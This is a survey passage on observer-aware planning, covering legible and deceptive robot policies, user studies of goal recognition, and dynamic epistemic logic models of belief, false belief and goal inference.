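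### Searching for a plan

Miura and Zilberstein's blocks example shows what a legible policy looks like when actions can fail. A robot is stacking blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks the word could also be RAMS. Efficiency is measured by the number of actions. Picking up a block always works, but when the robot tries to put one block on another, the block falls to the table one time in ten. The most efficient first step is to unstack the S, but the observer learns nothing from this because it is also an efficient first step for RAMS. The most legible policy starts by putting R on top of A. From there, RAMS would take more actions than ARMS, which makes the robot's intention clearer.

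Finding such policies is harder than solving an ordinary MDP. The usual methods calculate one best action for each state, but here the best action can also depend on how the agent got there. For example, when a robot reaches a given place, the observer may already be convinced or still be in doubt. Exact planning is intractable in the worst case, so Miura and Zilberstein compared an exact method with an approximate one.

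The exact method, AO\*, builds a tree of the agent's choices and their possible outcomes, and keeps extending the most promising part. The approximate method, UCT, runs many random simulations, with more for actions that have done well so far. It can stop at any time and return the best policy it has found. The test problems came from a maze, the blocks world and a pedestrian crossing. At the crossing, a self-driving car has to show a pedestrian that it has noticed them, and the most legible policy is to start braking immediately.

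With a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO\* failed to solve some of the problems, including the legible maze and the car that shows it has noticed the pedestrian. It did better in the blocks world, where it could rule out large parts of the tree. UCT ran up to 100,000 simulations per problem and improved on the ordinary, task-optimal policy in all but one. In that problem, the agent only had to avoid looking random, and the ordinary policy was already optimal. These experiments measured belief rewards calculated from the observer model, so they show that UCT can find behaviour that is legible according to that model, but not whether people would find it legible.

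### Using an ordinary planner, and what legibility costs

Persiani and Hellström avoid building a special planner. They presented their method at a workshop in 2021 and posted the paper online in 2026. An existing planner first generates $k$ different plans for the true goal by repeatedly ruling out the plans it has already found. For each plan, the method calculates what the observer would believe after every step and averages how close these beliefs are to certainty in the true goal. It then subtracts a penalty for length and selects the plan with the highest result:

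$$\text{score}(\pi) = \text{average legibility over the steps of } \pi \;-\; \gamma\,|\pi|$$

In this formula $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor.

The method translates each plan into the observer's view of the task before it calculates the beliefs. Persiani and Hellström illustrate this with a robot that searches a building for people while a commander watches its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that the map doesn't show. To make its destination clear on the commander's map, the robot crosses some of these obstacles rather than heading towards other rooms, even though this makes its path harder to travel.

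They tested the method on nine standard domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. The table compares the selected plans with the optimal plan in five of the domains, with $k = 200$ and an observer who sees every action. A value of 2 means the selected plan is twice as legible or twice as long as the optimal plan.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
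|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra length needed to make a plan more legible varies widely between domains. In the kitchen domain, a plan that is 26% longer is 43% more legible, but in the grid domain, a plan that is 35% longer is only 3% more legible. The best size for the penalty is hard to know in advance. Across all nine domains and all the observers tested, plans chosen without a penalty were on average 1.54 times as legible as the optimal plan and 2.09 times as long. With $\gamma = 0.01$, these ratios fell to 1.16 and 1.36, and with $\gamma = 0.1$, both increases almost disappeared.

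The very long plans in logistics and the blocks world contain loops of repeated actions, which can raise legibility but add many actions to the plan. The scoring method partly rewards these loops because it averages over steps, so a plan can improve its score by adding steps at which the observer is already convinced. The penalty on length is therefore needed for much the same reason as the task reward in concealment.

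Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who miss some of the actions or their details. With 80% of this information missing, the legibility gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, but in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. They conclude that legibility with real data is hard to predict from these tests.

### Do people recognise the goal sooner?

*Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) tests legible policies on people, using a simpler reward that ignores everything the observer saw earlier. The reward for an action is the probability an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing only that action, with all goals equally likely beforehand. In the hall, going left on the way to A would earn 0.95. Since this reward depends only on the current state and action, ordinary MDP methods can maximise it.

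The simplification makes planning much faster. In mazes of different sizes, the method always found a solution within a two-hour limit. An earlier method by Miura and colleagues, which tracks the observer's belief over time, failed in 40% to 60% of cases in most tests, but in only 4% to 13% in mazes of up to 100 states. When the number of possible goals varied, the two methods produced similarly legible behaviour.

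Faria and colleagues recruited 150 people online for their user study. Each participant watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which area it was heading for. Some participants saw only a robot that followed the legible policy, while the others saw only one that followed the most efficient policy.

| Measure | Legible policy | Efficient policy |
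|---|---|---|
| correct guesses | 85% | 70% |
| average time to a correct guess | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the increase in correct guesses is the most convincing. The times are harder to interpret because a wrong guess counted as the full length of the video, so part of the 2.5-second advantage may come from participants guessing correctly more often rather than deciding sooner. The difference in confidence is small. Still, the study shows that a planner can use a simple model of goal inference to produce behaviour that people understand better.

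How legible a robot's movement is can also depend on where people are standing. In an earlier study by the same group, a robot served water to groups of three people. Its legible movements generally helped them work together, but to people in some positions, a movement seemed aimed at someone other than the intended person. The group later developed a method that takes each person's viewpoint into account.

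### When the observer sees only part of the route

Miura and Zilberstein's framework assumes that the observer always sees the state of the world. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops this assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after every action. An observation might be the agent's position, or nothing if the agent is out of sight. The observer must therefore estimate where the agent is as well as where it is going. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so it can still calculate the observer's belief. The extension also allows the agent's goal to change along the way.

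In one experiment, an agent moves through a maze with three possible goals, and the observer can see only a single row of cells. When its goal is on the left, the agent goes to the leftmost visible cell and steps in and out of view several times before moving on. Its disappearance is also evidence of its goal, because an agent going elsewhere would probably have appeared next in a neighbouring visible cell. The agent does not do this when it has only a short way left to go. Its reward at each step is higher when the observer believes more strongly in its true goal, so signalling early adds more reward when more steps remain.

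The combined reward for legibility and movement was −3.59, compared with −4.12 for an agent that took the shortest route. The movement penalty rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. In another maze, the observer had a 50% chance of seeing the agent each time it entered a visible cell. The agent chose a longer route with more visible cells, where it was more likely to be seen without having to wait.

Here too the agent might never arrive, because once the observer is almost certain, the distance-based legibility reward is close to zero and the agent loses almost nothing by staying put. Lepers and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each move to the reward. These experiments used simulated observers, so we don't yet know whether a person would read the repeated appearances as a signal.

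### Deceiving an observer who can interfere

The same posterior can drive a deceptive planner. Suttle and colleagues start from two costs that earlier work had defined for an observer who only watches. "Exaggeration", which corresponds to misleading, compares the true goal $G^*$ with the most probable false one:

$$f_{\text{exaggerate}} = 1 + P(G^*) - \max_{G \neq G^*} P(G)$$

"Ambiguity", which corresponds to concealment, adds up the differences between the probabilities of all the candidates:

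$$f_{\text{ambiguous}} = \sum_{G,\, G'} |P(G) - P(G')|$$

The planner minimises one of these costs. If R is going to A, the exaggeration cost after the first move is 1.90 for left, 1.00 for middle and 0.10 for right. The ambiguity cost for middle is zero.

This planner needs no weight such as $\lambda$ to prevent the agent from standing still, because it considers only policies that reach the true goal with the highest possible probability. Such a policy may still linger in places where doing so makes it no less deceptive, so a further optimisation step selects the quickest of the equally deceptive policies.

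An observer that only watches may not give the actor much reason to hide. MacNally and colleagues found it hard to think of meaningful cases of concealment from an entirely passive observer. In Suttle and colleagues' model, the observer can block parts of the map or make them harder to cross. It chooses the intervention that would hinder the actor most, given what it believes about the actor's goal. In the hall, O might be able to close either the door to A or the door to B.

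The actor then aims to give the observer as little useful information as possible. Suttle and colleagues measure this by the value of information, which is how much the observer's beliefs help it choose a damaging intervention. This differs from entropy because some uncertainty doesn't affect the observer's choice. If closing the same door would block the way to both A and B, R would gain nothing by hiding which one it was heading for.

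In tests on grid maps, this approach led to more efficient journeys than planning for a passive observer or for the worst possible intervention. The advantage appeared when the observer intervened during the critical part of the journey, while deception could still affect its choice.

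## How dynamic epistemic logic represents actions and beliefs

A planner based on dynamic epistemic logic keeps a set of ways the world might be and a record of which ones each agent considers possible. It updates both after every action, without needing probabilities. Because the record covers every agent, it also captures what the agents believe about each other's beliefs.

### Worlds and arrows

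An epistemic model has three parts, $M = \langle W, (\to_i), V \rangle$:

- $W$ is a set of worlds. Each world is one way things might be.
- $\to_i$ is the accessibility relation of agent $i$, which one can picture as arrows between worlds. An arrow $w \to_i v$ means that in world $w$, agent $i$ considers $v$ possible.
- $V$ is the valuation, which lists the basic facts that hold in each world.

An epistemic state is a model with one or more designated worlds. A single designated world is the actual world. Several designated worlds represent the view of someone who cannot tell which of them is actual.

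Before R moves, the model of the hall has two worlds, $w_A$, where R's goal is A, and $w_B$, where R's goal is B. R knows its own goal, so its only arrow from each world leads back to the same world. O cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it has arrows from each world to both.

A formula is true or false at a particular world:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M, w &\models p && \text{iff } p \in V(w) \\
M, w &\models \neg\varphi && \text{iff not } M, w \models \varphi \\
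M, w &\models \varphi \land \psi && \text{iff } M, w \models \varphi \text{ and } M, w \models \psi \\
M, w &\models B_i\varphi && \text{iff } M, v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w \to_i v
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line means that an agent believes whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible. In the hall, O believes neither $g_A$ nor $g_B$, because each is false in one of the worlds O considers possible. But R knows its goal in both worlds, so $B_O(B_R g_A \lor B_R g_B)$ is true, meaning O believes that R has a definite view about its own goal.

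The arrows have no weights, so an observer who gives A a probability of 0.5 has the same two-world model as one who gives it 0.95, as long as neither has ruled out B.

### Knowledge can't be false, but belief can

The knowledge operator, $K_i$, has the same truth condition as $B_i$, but logicians place different conditions on the arrows for each. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) lists the usual conditions, known as S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

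| Condition on the arrows | What it guarantees | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | whatever the agent knows is true | yes | no |
| serial: every world has at least one arrow leaving it | the agent never believes a contradiction | yes | yes |
| transitive: if $w \to v$ and $v \to u$, then $w \to u$ | an agent that believes something believes that it does | yes | yes |
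| Euclidean: if $w \to v$ and $w \to u$, then $v \to u$ | an agent that doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't | yes | yes |

S5 relations are also symmetric, so their arrows always run both ways. Under S5, the agent always considers the actual world possible, so whatever it knows is true. KD45 drops that requirement. O may then rule out the actual world and believe something false about it.

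Most epistemic planners represent either knowledge or belief. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) represent both in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Each agent has one set of arrows for knowledge and another for belief, and every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow. An agent therefore believes everything it knows, but may also believe things it doesn't know. For example, someone who left a key in a drawer an hour ago can believe it is still there without knowing it. Engesser et al. argue that the difference matters in practice because a decision based on knowledge has stronger guarantees than one based on belief.

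### Describing an action and who notices it

An event model describes an action much as an epistemic model describes a situation. It contains a set of events that might be happening when the agent acts and, for each agent, arrows between those events. An arrow $e \to_i f$ means that when $e$ happens, agent $i$ thinks $f$ may be happening. Each event has a precondition, $pre(e)$, which may be a formula about beliefs, and an effect, $post(e)$, which lists the facts the event makes true or false. The model designates one or more events as the ones that may really occur.

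The product update, written $s \otimes a$, combines a state $s$ with an action $a$ to give the next state:

1. Pair each world $w$ with each event $e$ whose precondition holds in $w$. These pairs $(w, e)$ are the new worlds.
2. Give $(w, e)$ the facts of $w$, changed as $post(e)$ requires.
3. Draw an arrow $(w, e) \to_i (v, f)$ whenever $w \to_i v$ and $e \to_i f$.
4. Designate $(w, e)$ if both $w$ and $e$ were designated.

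The third step determines what each agent believes after the action. O considers the pair $(v, f)$ possible if it already considered $v$ possible and $f$ is compatible with what it noticed of the action.

### Moving a key while O looks away

Suppose R and O are in a room with a key in a drawer. O looks away, and R moves the key to a shelf. Let $k$ stand for "the key is in the drawer".

At the start a single world, $w$, is enough. In it $k$ is true, and both agents have an arrow from $w$ to itself, so both believe $k$ and each believes that the other does. The action has two events, of which only "move" is designated:

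| Event | Precondition | Effect | R's arrow leads to | O's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move | $k$ | $k$ becomes false | move | nothing |
| nothing | none | none | nothing | nothing |

When R moves the key, O thinks that nothing is happening. Both preconditions hold in $w$, so the product update gives two worlds:

| World | Where the key is | R's arrow leads to | O's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
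| (w, move), the actual world | on the shelf | (w, move) | (w, nothing) |
| (w, nothing) | in the drawer | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

O's only arrow from the actual world leads to (w, nothing), where the key is still in the drawer. So O falsely believes that the key is in the drawer ($B_O k$ is true but $k$ is false).

The second-order formula $B_R B_O k$ is true at the actual world if $B_O k$ is true at every world R's arrows lead to from there. R's only arrow leads back to the actual world, where $B_O k$ is true, so R correctly believes that O believes the key is in the drawer. $B_O B_R k$ is also true at the actual world, because O's arrow leads to (w, nothing), R's arrow from there leads back to (w, nothing), and $k$ is true in that world. O is therefore wrong about R's beliefs as well as about the key.

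The false belief comes from O's one-way arrow from "move" to "nothing". If all the arrows in the state and the event model met the S5 conditions, the arrows in the product would too, and no action could deceive O. Bolander drops the S5 conditions for this reason when he introduces private actions, which only some agents notice.

With different arrows, the same physical action would produce different beliefs. If O were watching, its arrow from "move" would lead back to "move", and it would believe that the key was on the shelf. If O could see R at the drawer but not what R was doing, it would have arrows from each event to both events and would be undecided about where the key was. An event model can also give each bystander a different view. In one of Bolander's examples, a father phones a post office to ask about a parcel. People standing next to him hear the question but not the answer,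 while others don't know that he has made a call.

Writing these arrows by hand for every action is laborious. Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, keep track of who can see whom and generate the arrows from that. Each action produces two copies of the current worlds, one with the action's effects and one without. The arrows lead to the changed copy for agents who see the action and to the unchanged copy for everyone else. In the example with the key, the unchanged copy is (w, nothing). The robot can then answer a question such as "Where does R believe that O believes the key is?" by trying each location in the formula and reporting those that make it true.

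### What counts as a plan

In an epistemic planning task, the initial state is an epistemic state $s_0$, the actions come from a finite library of event models, and the goal is a formula $\varphi$, which may contain belief operators. A solution is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the library that ends in a state where the formula is true:

$$s_0 \otimes a_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes a_n \models \varphi$$

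Each action must also be applicable in the state where it is performed, meaning that every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event. If the final state has several designated worlds, the goal formula must be true in all of them.

Suppose R wants the key out of the drawer and wants O to keep believing it is there, so the goal is $\neg k \land B_O k$. O is watching at first, but R can ring a bell that makes O look away. The library has two actions, "ring" and "move", and O's arrow from "move" depends on whether O is watching when R moves the key. Moving the key first fails because O sees it, whether or not R rings the bell afterwards. Ringing the bell and then moving the key achieves the goal. All three plans leave the key on the shelf, so a planner with the goal $\neg k$ alone would choose the shortest one, which is to move the key while O is watching.

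Bolander's birthday-present task also uses an arrow that depends on a condition. Anyone in the same place as the father sees him wrap the present, so if his daughter is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office.

A fixed sequence can include unnecessary actions when the actor will learn something on the way. If the present could be at either of two post offices, a fixed sequence that is sure to work takes six actions, because the father must visit both. A conditional plan lets him go home after the first visit if he finds the present there, in which case he takes only four actions. Bolander defines such plans as policies, which assign an action to each state. A policy must choose the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart.

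Researchers have often described planning tasks in formats tied to their own planners. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) defines a common language, based on dynamic epistemic logic, for describing these tasks. This makes it easier to compare planners on the same problems.

### Planning from the actor's own view

So far the initial state has had a single designated world, as if R knew everything relevant to the task. Now suppose R can't see whether O is watching. O is in fact looking away, so moving the key now would give O the false belief R wants, but R can't rely on this. R's own version of the state has two designated worlds, one in which O is watching and one in which O isn't.

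| Plan | If O is watching at the start | If O is looking away at the start |
|---|---|---|
| move | O believes the key is on the shelf | O believes the key is in the drawer |
| ring, then move | O believes the key is in the drawer | O believes the key is in the drawer |

After "move" alone, $B_O k$ is true in the actual world but $B_R B_O k$ is false. If R rings the bell first, both are true, so R should ring it even though an outsider could tell that O would believe $k$ without it.

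Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, state the general rule. Let $s^i$ be agent $i$'s local state, in which the designated worlds are all those that $i$ considers possible. Then

$$s^i \models \varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad s \models K_i\varphi$$

A formula holds from agent $i$'s point of view exactly when $i$ knows it. The same holds for belief, with $B_i$ in place of $K_i$. If R plans from its own local state towards the goal $B_O p$, a plan is accepted only if it leads to $B_R B_O p$, where R believes that O believes $p$.

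The difference between the two formulas also appears in cooperative tasks. In an example from Bolander's *Epistemic Planning* (2020), one agent sends another a message that may get lost. If it arrives, both agents know its content, but the sender doesn't know that the receiver does.

When R's beliefs can be false, $B_R B_O p$ does not guarantee $B_O p$. In a variant of the marble task that Dissing and Bolander describe, Sally leaves the room but secretly watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, so Anne wrongly believes that Sally still thinks it is in the basket. Similarly, if O had a mirror that R didn't know about, R's plan with the key would fail, and R would have no reason to suspect it.

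A plan that relies on someone else's actions requires another change of perspective. Engesser and colleagues describe Anne, who leaves her flat key under the doormat for her friend Bob. She knows he would find it if he looked there, so from her point of view looking there is sure to succeed. But she also knows that Bob doesn't know where the key is. To work out what she can expect him to do, she has to plan from her view of his view, $(s^{\text{Anne}})^{\text{Bob}}$. In that state, looking under the mat might fail, so she adds a phone call to the plan.

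### When O finds the drawer empty

Suppose O now opens the drawer in front of R. The event "see that the drawer is empty" has the precondition $\neg k$ and no effects, and both agents notice it. The product update keeps the actual world, (w, move), which satisfies the precondition, and removes (w, nothing), which does not. O considered only (w, nothing) possible, so O now has no arrows from the actual world.

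By the truth condition for belief, $B_O\varphi$ is then true for every formula $\varphi$, because O has no accessible worlds and so none in which $\varphi$ is false. For example, O believes both that the key is in the drawer and that it isn't. A planner with the goal $B_O g_A$ would therefore accept any plan that contradicted O's beliefs about anything, since O would then believe $g_A$ along with every other formula.

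Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, illustrate the same failure with Alice, who thinks she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door is open. Product update can remove possibilities, but it cannot restore one that an agent has already dismissed. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin note that the KD45 conditions may no longer hold after an agent with a false belief observes the truth. O needs belief revision, a rule for giving up an old belief to accept a new one.

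Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin avoid the problem by recording O's attitude to each fact directly, without listing worlds. For each fact, their model records whether O has a true belief about it and whether O has a "mere belief", meaning one that doesn't amount to knowledge. The story of the key then looks like this:

| Step | True belief? | Mere belief? | O's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| O watches the key in the drawer | yes | no | knowledge by observation |
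| O looks away | yes | yes | lucky belief |
| R moves the key | no | yes | false belief |
| O looks in the drawer | yes | no | knowledge by observation |

Revision then means changing two entries in the last row. The method relies on the strong assumptions that all knowledge comes from observation and that agents never lose a belief about something they aren't observing. It can represent beliefs about beliefs, but no deeper nesting. It also can't represent a case where R sees that O isn't watching the key but has no idea what O believes about the key.

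Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, report that there is no established theory of belief revision for models with worlds and arrows. A common remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility, so that an agent can return to one it had considered unlikely. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility rankings cannot represent public announcements that only raise doubt. For example, if Bob says only that the door might be open, Alice should become undecided without adopting any new belief about the facts. Their own update adds worlds in which the old belief is false. An actor that wanted to move O from a false belief to doubt would need to predict this sort of change.

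Thielscher and Son instead adapt the standard conditions for rational revision to several agents. For example, the agent must end up with the new belief, and its beliefs must be consistent unless the new belief is a contradiction. When the new belief contradicts an old one, the simplest rule that meets their conditions for a single revision erases every agent's beliefs about the facts and then adds the new belief. A gentler rule uses an event model to change the facts in the worlds that the agent considers possible so that they fit the new belief.

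These conditions apply only to beliefs about facts, so they don't specify what the agent should think about anyone else's beliefs. If O uses the gentler rule after opening the drawer, it comes to believe that the key is gone but still believes that R thinks the key is there. That is reasonable if O thinks someone else removed the key, but not if it suspects R.

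## How goal inference is put into the logic

In the logic described so far, O sees R move left in the hall but learns nothing about R's goal. The event "left" has the precondition that R is at the start of the hall, and its only effect is to change R's position. Both agents notice the event, so it has an arrow to itself for each of them. The precondition holds in both $w_A$ and $w_B$, so the product update keeps a copy of each, and O still can't tell them apart. The same is true of the middle and right moves. A planner with the goal $B_O g_A$ would find no solution of any length, because a robot whose goal is B can also walk up to A.

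Goal inference depends on whether an action is sensible given the agent's goal, but a precondition specifies only whether the action is possible. R can go left whatever its goal is, but going left makes much more sense if the goal is A than if it is B. The Bayesian observer works this out from the costs of the journeys, which event models do not contain.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues pointed out in *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (2022) that neither dynamic epistemic logic nor epistemic planning takes account of what agents expect. Bolander's *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (2023) listed goals and intentions among the open questions for epistemic planning, along with a form of coordination that allows for goal recognition. Agents in later logics can have expectations, but a modeller still has to specify which actions make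 sense for each goal.

The modeller can put goal inference into the logic in at least four ways: write goals into the preconditions, list the expected actions in each world, rank the worlds by plausibility, or have the planner call a separate goal recogniser.

### Writing the goal into the precondition

The simplest fix is to give "left" the precondition $g_A$. Only $w_A$ satisfies it, so the product update removes $w_B$ and O comes to believe that R's goal is A. The move has the same effect on O as a public announcement of $g_A$.

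Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, propose that moves could work as implicit announcements. In one of their examples, two agents share a chess piece on a row of five cells. One agent can only move it left and knows that cell 1 is a target. The other can only move it right and knows that cell 5 is a target. Neither knows about the other's target, so they may push the piece back and forth forever. If each assumed the other was acting efficiently, the second agent would learn from the first push to the left that a target lay on that side. Bolander and colleagues leave this kind of inference to future work.

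A precondition also restricts what R can do. If "left" requires $g_A$, a robot heading for B cannot go left, so it cannot feint. To allow feints, the modeller has to split the move into two events:

| Event | Precondition | R's arrow leads to | O's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest left | $g_A$ | honest left | honest left |
| feigned left | $g_B$ | feigned left | honest left |

If R's goal is B and it goes left, the actual world is ($w_B$, feigned left). O's only arrow from there leads to ($w_A$, honest left), so O falsely believes $g_A$. This false belief has the same structure as O's false belief about the key in the drawer, and it breaks down in the same way if O later sees R do something that only a robot heading for B can do.

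In this repair the modeller does O's goal inference by hand, specifying in advance which goal O will infer from every move from every position. The planner cannot check these judgements against the layout of the hall, and if someone moved a wall, the modeller would have to go through them all again.

### Listing the expected actions in each world

*Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) adds expected behaviour to an epistemic model. The result is an expectation model, $M = \langle S, \sim, V, Exp \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of worlds, $\sim$ the accessibility relations and $V$ the valuation, as in an ordinary epistemic model. The relations meet the S5 conditions, so the model represents knowledge. $Exp$ gives each world a set of action sequences that the agents can expect to see if that world is the actual one.

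These sets can be infinite, so van Ditmarsch and colleagues write them as regular expressions. In this notation, $a \cdot b$ means $a$ followed by $b$, $a + b$ means either one, and $a^*$ means $a$ repeated any number of times, including none.

When the agents observe a sequence of actions $w$, the model changes to $M|_w$ as follows:

1. Keep a world only if $w$ is the beginning of at least one sequence expected there.
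2. In each world that remains, discard the expected sequences that don't begin with $w$, and remove $w$ from the front of the others.
3. Leave the facts, and the arrows between the remaining worlds, as they were.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the rule with greetings. People in the Netherlands often kiss three times on the cheek (left, right, left), while people elsewhere in Europe usually kiss only twice. An agent doesn't know whether Simon has Dutch connections, so the model has two worlds. The expectation is left · right · left in the first world and left · right in the second. After two kisses both worlds remain, so the agent has learned nothing. A third kiss removes the second world, so the agent then knows that Simon has Dutch connections.

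An ordinary epistemic model is the special case in which every world allows every sequence of actions. In such a model, watching someone's behaviour never removes a world, so O learned nothing from R's move to the left.

The logic that goes with these models is public observation logic. It adds two operators, in which $\pi$ is a set of possible observations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M, s &\models [\pi]\varphi && \text{iff } M|_w, s \models \varphi \text{ for every } w \in \pi \text{ that begins a sequence in } Exp(s) \\
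M, s &\models \langle\pi\rangle\varphi && \text{iff } M|_w, s \models \varphi \text{ for some } w \in \pi \text{ that begins a sequence in } Exp(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

To use an expectation model in the hall, the modeller has to decide which moves O expects for each goal. One rule is that O expects any first move whose extra cost stays within a fixed allowance. The result depends on the size of the allowance:

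| Extra cost O allows | Expected first moves in $w_A$ | Expected first moves in $w_B$ | After left | After middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | middle | middle | no worlds remain | O is undecided |
| 1, 2 or 3 | left, middle | middle, right | O knows $g_A$ | O is undecided |
| 4 or more | left, middle, right | left, middle, right | O is undecided | O is undecided |

If O expects only optimal plans, a move to the left fits neither goal, and the update deletes every world. With an allowance of 1, O learns from a left move that the goal is A, but learns nothing from a middle move. With an allowance of 4, O learns nothing from R's first move. The allowance works much like $\beta$ in the noisy-rationality model, but it divides moves sharply into expected and impossible ones. O therefore either knows the goal or has learned nothing, and cannot hold an intermediate belief such as a posterior of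 0.68.

### When the true world disappears

Suppose the allowance is 1 and R goes right although its goal is A. The update deletes $w_A$ because O doesn't expect that move from a robot going to A. But $w_A$ was the actual world, so the model can no longer be used to evaluate what O believes in the real situation. O knows $g_B$ in $w_B$, the only remaining world, but this doesn't show that R has misled O.

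The formulas show the same problem. At $w_A$, $[\text{right}]K_O g_B$ is true, but only vacuously, because "right" doesn't begin any sequence expected there. For the same reason, $[\text{right}]K_O g_A$ and even $[\text{right}](g_A \land \neg g_A)$ are true. The formula $\langle\text{right}\rangle K_O g_B$ is false because it requires "right" to be an expected move.

This matters for planning because Chakraborty and colleagues use the second operator to express the search for a plan. A plan that achieves $\varphi$ exists if $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ is true, where $\pi$ contains all the action sequences that the planner may consider. With an allowance of 1 and A as R's goal, a planner could find that left makes O know $g_A$ and that middle leaves O undecided. It could never find a plan that misleads O, because the operator covers only behaviour that O would expect from R given its real goal,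 and the S5 conditions rule out false knowledge in any case.

Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which a plan reveals a farming drone's goal to one observer but not another. The drone may be flying up and right to look for water, down and left to look for power, or in clockwise squares to patrol. A search for water or power can include at most one wrong move. Agent a considers all three explanations possible, while agent b has ruled out patrolling. Chakraborty and colleagues ask whether the drone has a plan after which b knows that it is looking for water but a still thinks it may be patrolling. Two steps to the right achieve this, because they include too many wrong moves for a search for power but could be the start of a clockwise square.

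In their framework, finding out whether such a plan exists is a model-checking problem, in which a program checks whether a formula is true in a given model. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for the full logic. A program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but it may take a very long time. Checking one given plan takes only polynomial time. Public observation logic is much easier to work with than general epistemic planning, where the existence of a plan is undecidable, but it assumes that every agent sees every action. Chakraborty and colleagues leave private observations and changing expectations to later research.

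Observers can also differ in what they expect. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *On Simple Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents*, describe two children watching a robot vacuum cleaner that may be going to the bottom left of the floor to recharge or to the top right to empty its debris. Alice knows that a glitch can cause a wrong move on the way to the debris area, but Bob doesn't. When the robot moves one step left, Bob concludes that it is going to recharge, while Alice still considers both destinations possible. The model needs separate worlds for a debris trip with an error and one without, and only Alice considers the world with the error possible.

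The hall would need the same treatment if it had two observers with different allowances. Such differences are useful to a robot that has to reveal its goal to one person and hide it from another. *Hidden Protocols* opens with a case of this kind, in which Kate says in a 1950s café that she is musical and likes Kathleen Ferrier's voice. Jane recognises this as code for Kate being gay, while Ann hears only a remark about music.

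An expectation model therefore needs a set of expected sequences for every world. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat the rules behind these sets as "given by nature" and don't explain where they come from. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them by watching many earlier journeys or compute them with planning techniques. The allowance in the hall is a simple version of the second method.

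### Ranking worlds by plausibility

A plausibility order avoids the missing-world problem by ranking unlikely worlds lower instead of deleting them. Bolander and Grosinger's *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* uses two relations for each agent $i$. The relation $\sim_i$ links worlds that the agent can't tell apart. The relation $\leq_i$ ranks worlds by plausibility, and $w <_i v$ means that $i$ finds $w$ more plausible than $v$. An agent knows what holds in all the worlds it can't distinguish from the actual one, and believes what holds in the most plausible of them.

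Events have a ranking too. Let each move in the hall consist of two events, one with the precondition $g_A$ and the other with $g_B$. O can't tell which is happening, but may find one more plausible. The modeller can take the ranking from the cost table by putting the goal with the smaller extra cost first. The combined ranking of worlds and events after a move follows this rule:

$$(w, e) \leq_i' (v, f) \quad\text{iff}\quad (e <_i f \text{ and } i \text{ ranks } w \text{ and } v \text{ against each other}) \text{ or } (e \simeq_i f \text{ and } w \leq_i v)$$

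Here $e \simeq_i f$ means that $i$ finds the two events equally plausible. If one event is more plausible than the other, it determines the new order. Otherwise the old order of the worlds stays in place. If R's goal is A, its first move has these effects:

| R's first move | Extra cost for A and B | O's ranking afterwards | O's belief about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 and 4 | $w_A$ above $w_B$ | A, correctly |
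| middle | 0 and 0 | equal | none |
| right | 4 and 1 | $w_B$ above $w_A$ | B, falsely |

After R goes right, $w_A$ is still in the model and still the actual world. There, O believes $g_B$ but doesn't know $g_B$, so $g_A \land B_O g_B$ is true and a planner can search for a plan that achieves it. No allowance is needed, because the ranking compares the two goals with each other rather than with a fixed limit. If R then turns towards A, that event favours A and O changes its mind. Unlike when it opened the empty drawer, O doesn't end up believing everything.

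However, the ranking doesn't record how much more plausible one goal is than another. The goal with the smaller extra cost ranks first whether the difference is 0.01 or 3. The latest informative move also overrides everything before it, so one slight hint of B outweighs ten clear signs of A. This is close to the latest-move rule of thumb in Baker and colleagues' experiments. A plausibility order would do better than that rule when the latest moves suit both goals, because they leave the earlier ranking in place.

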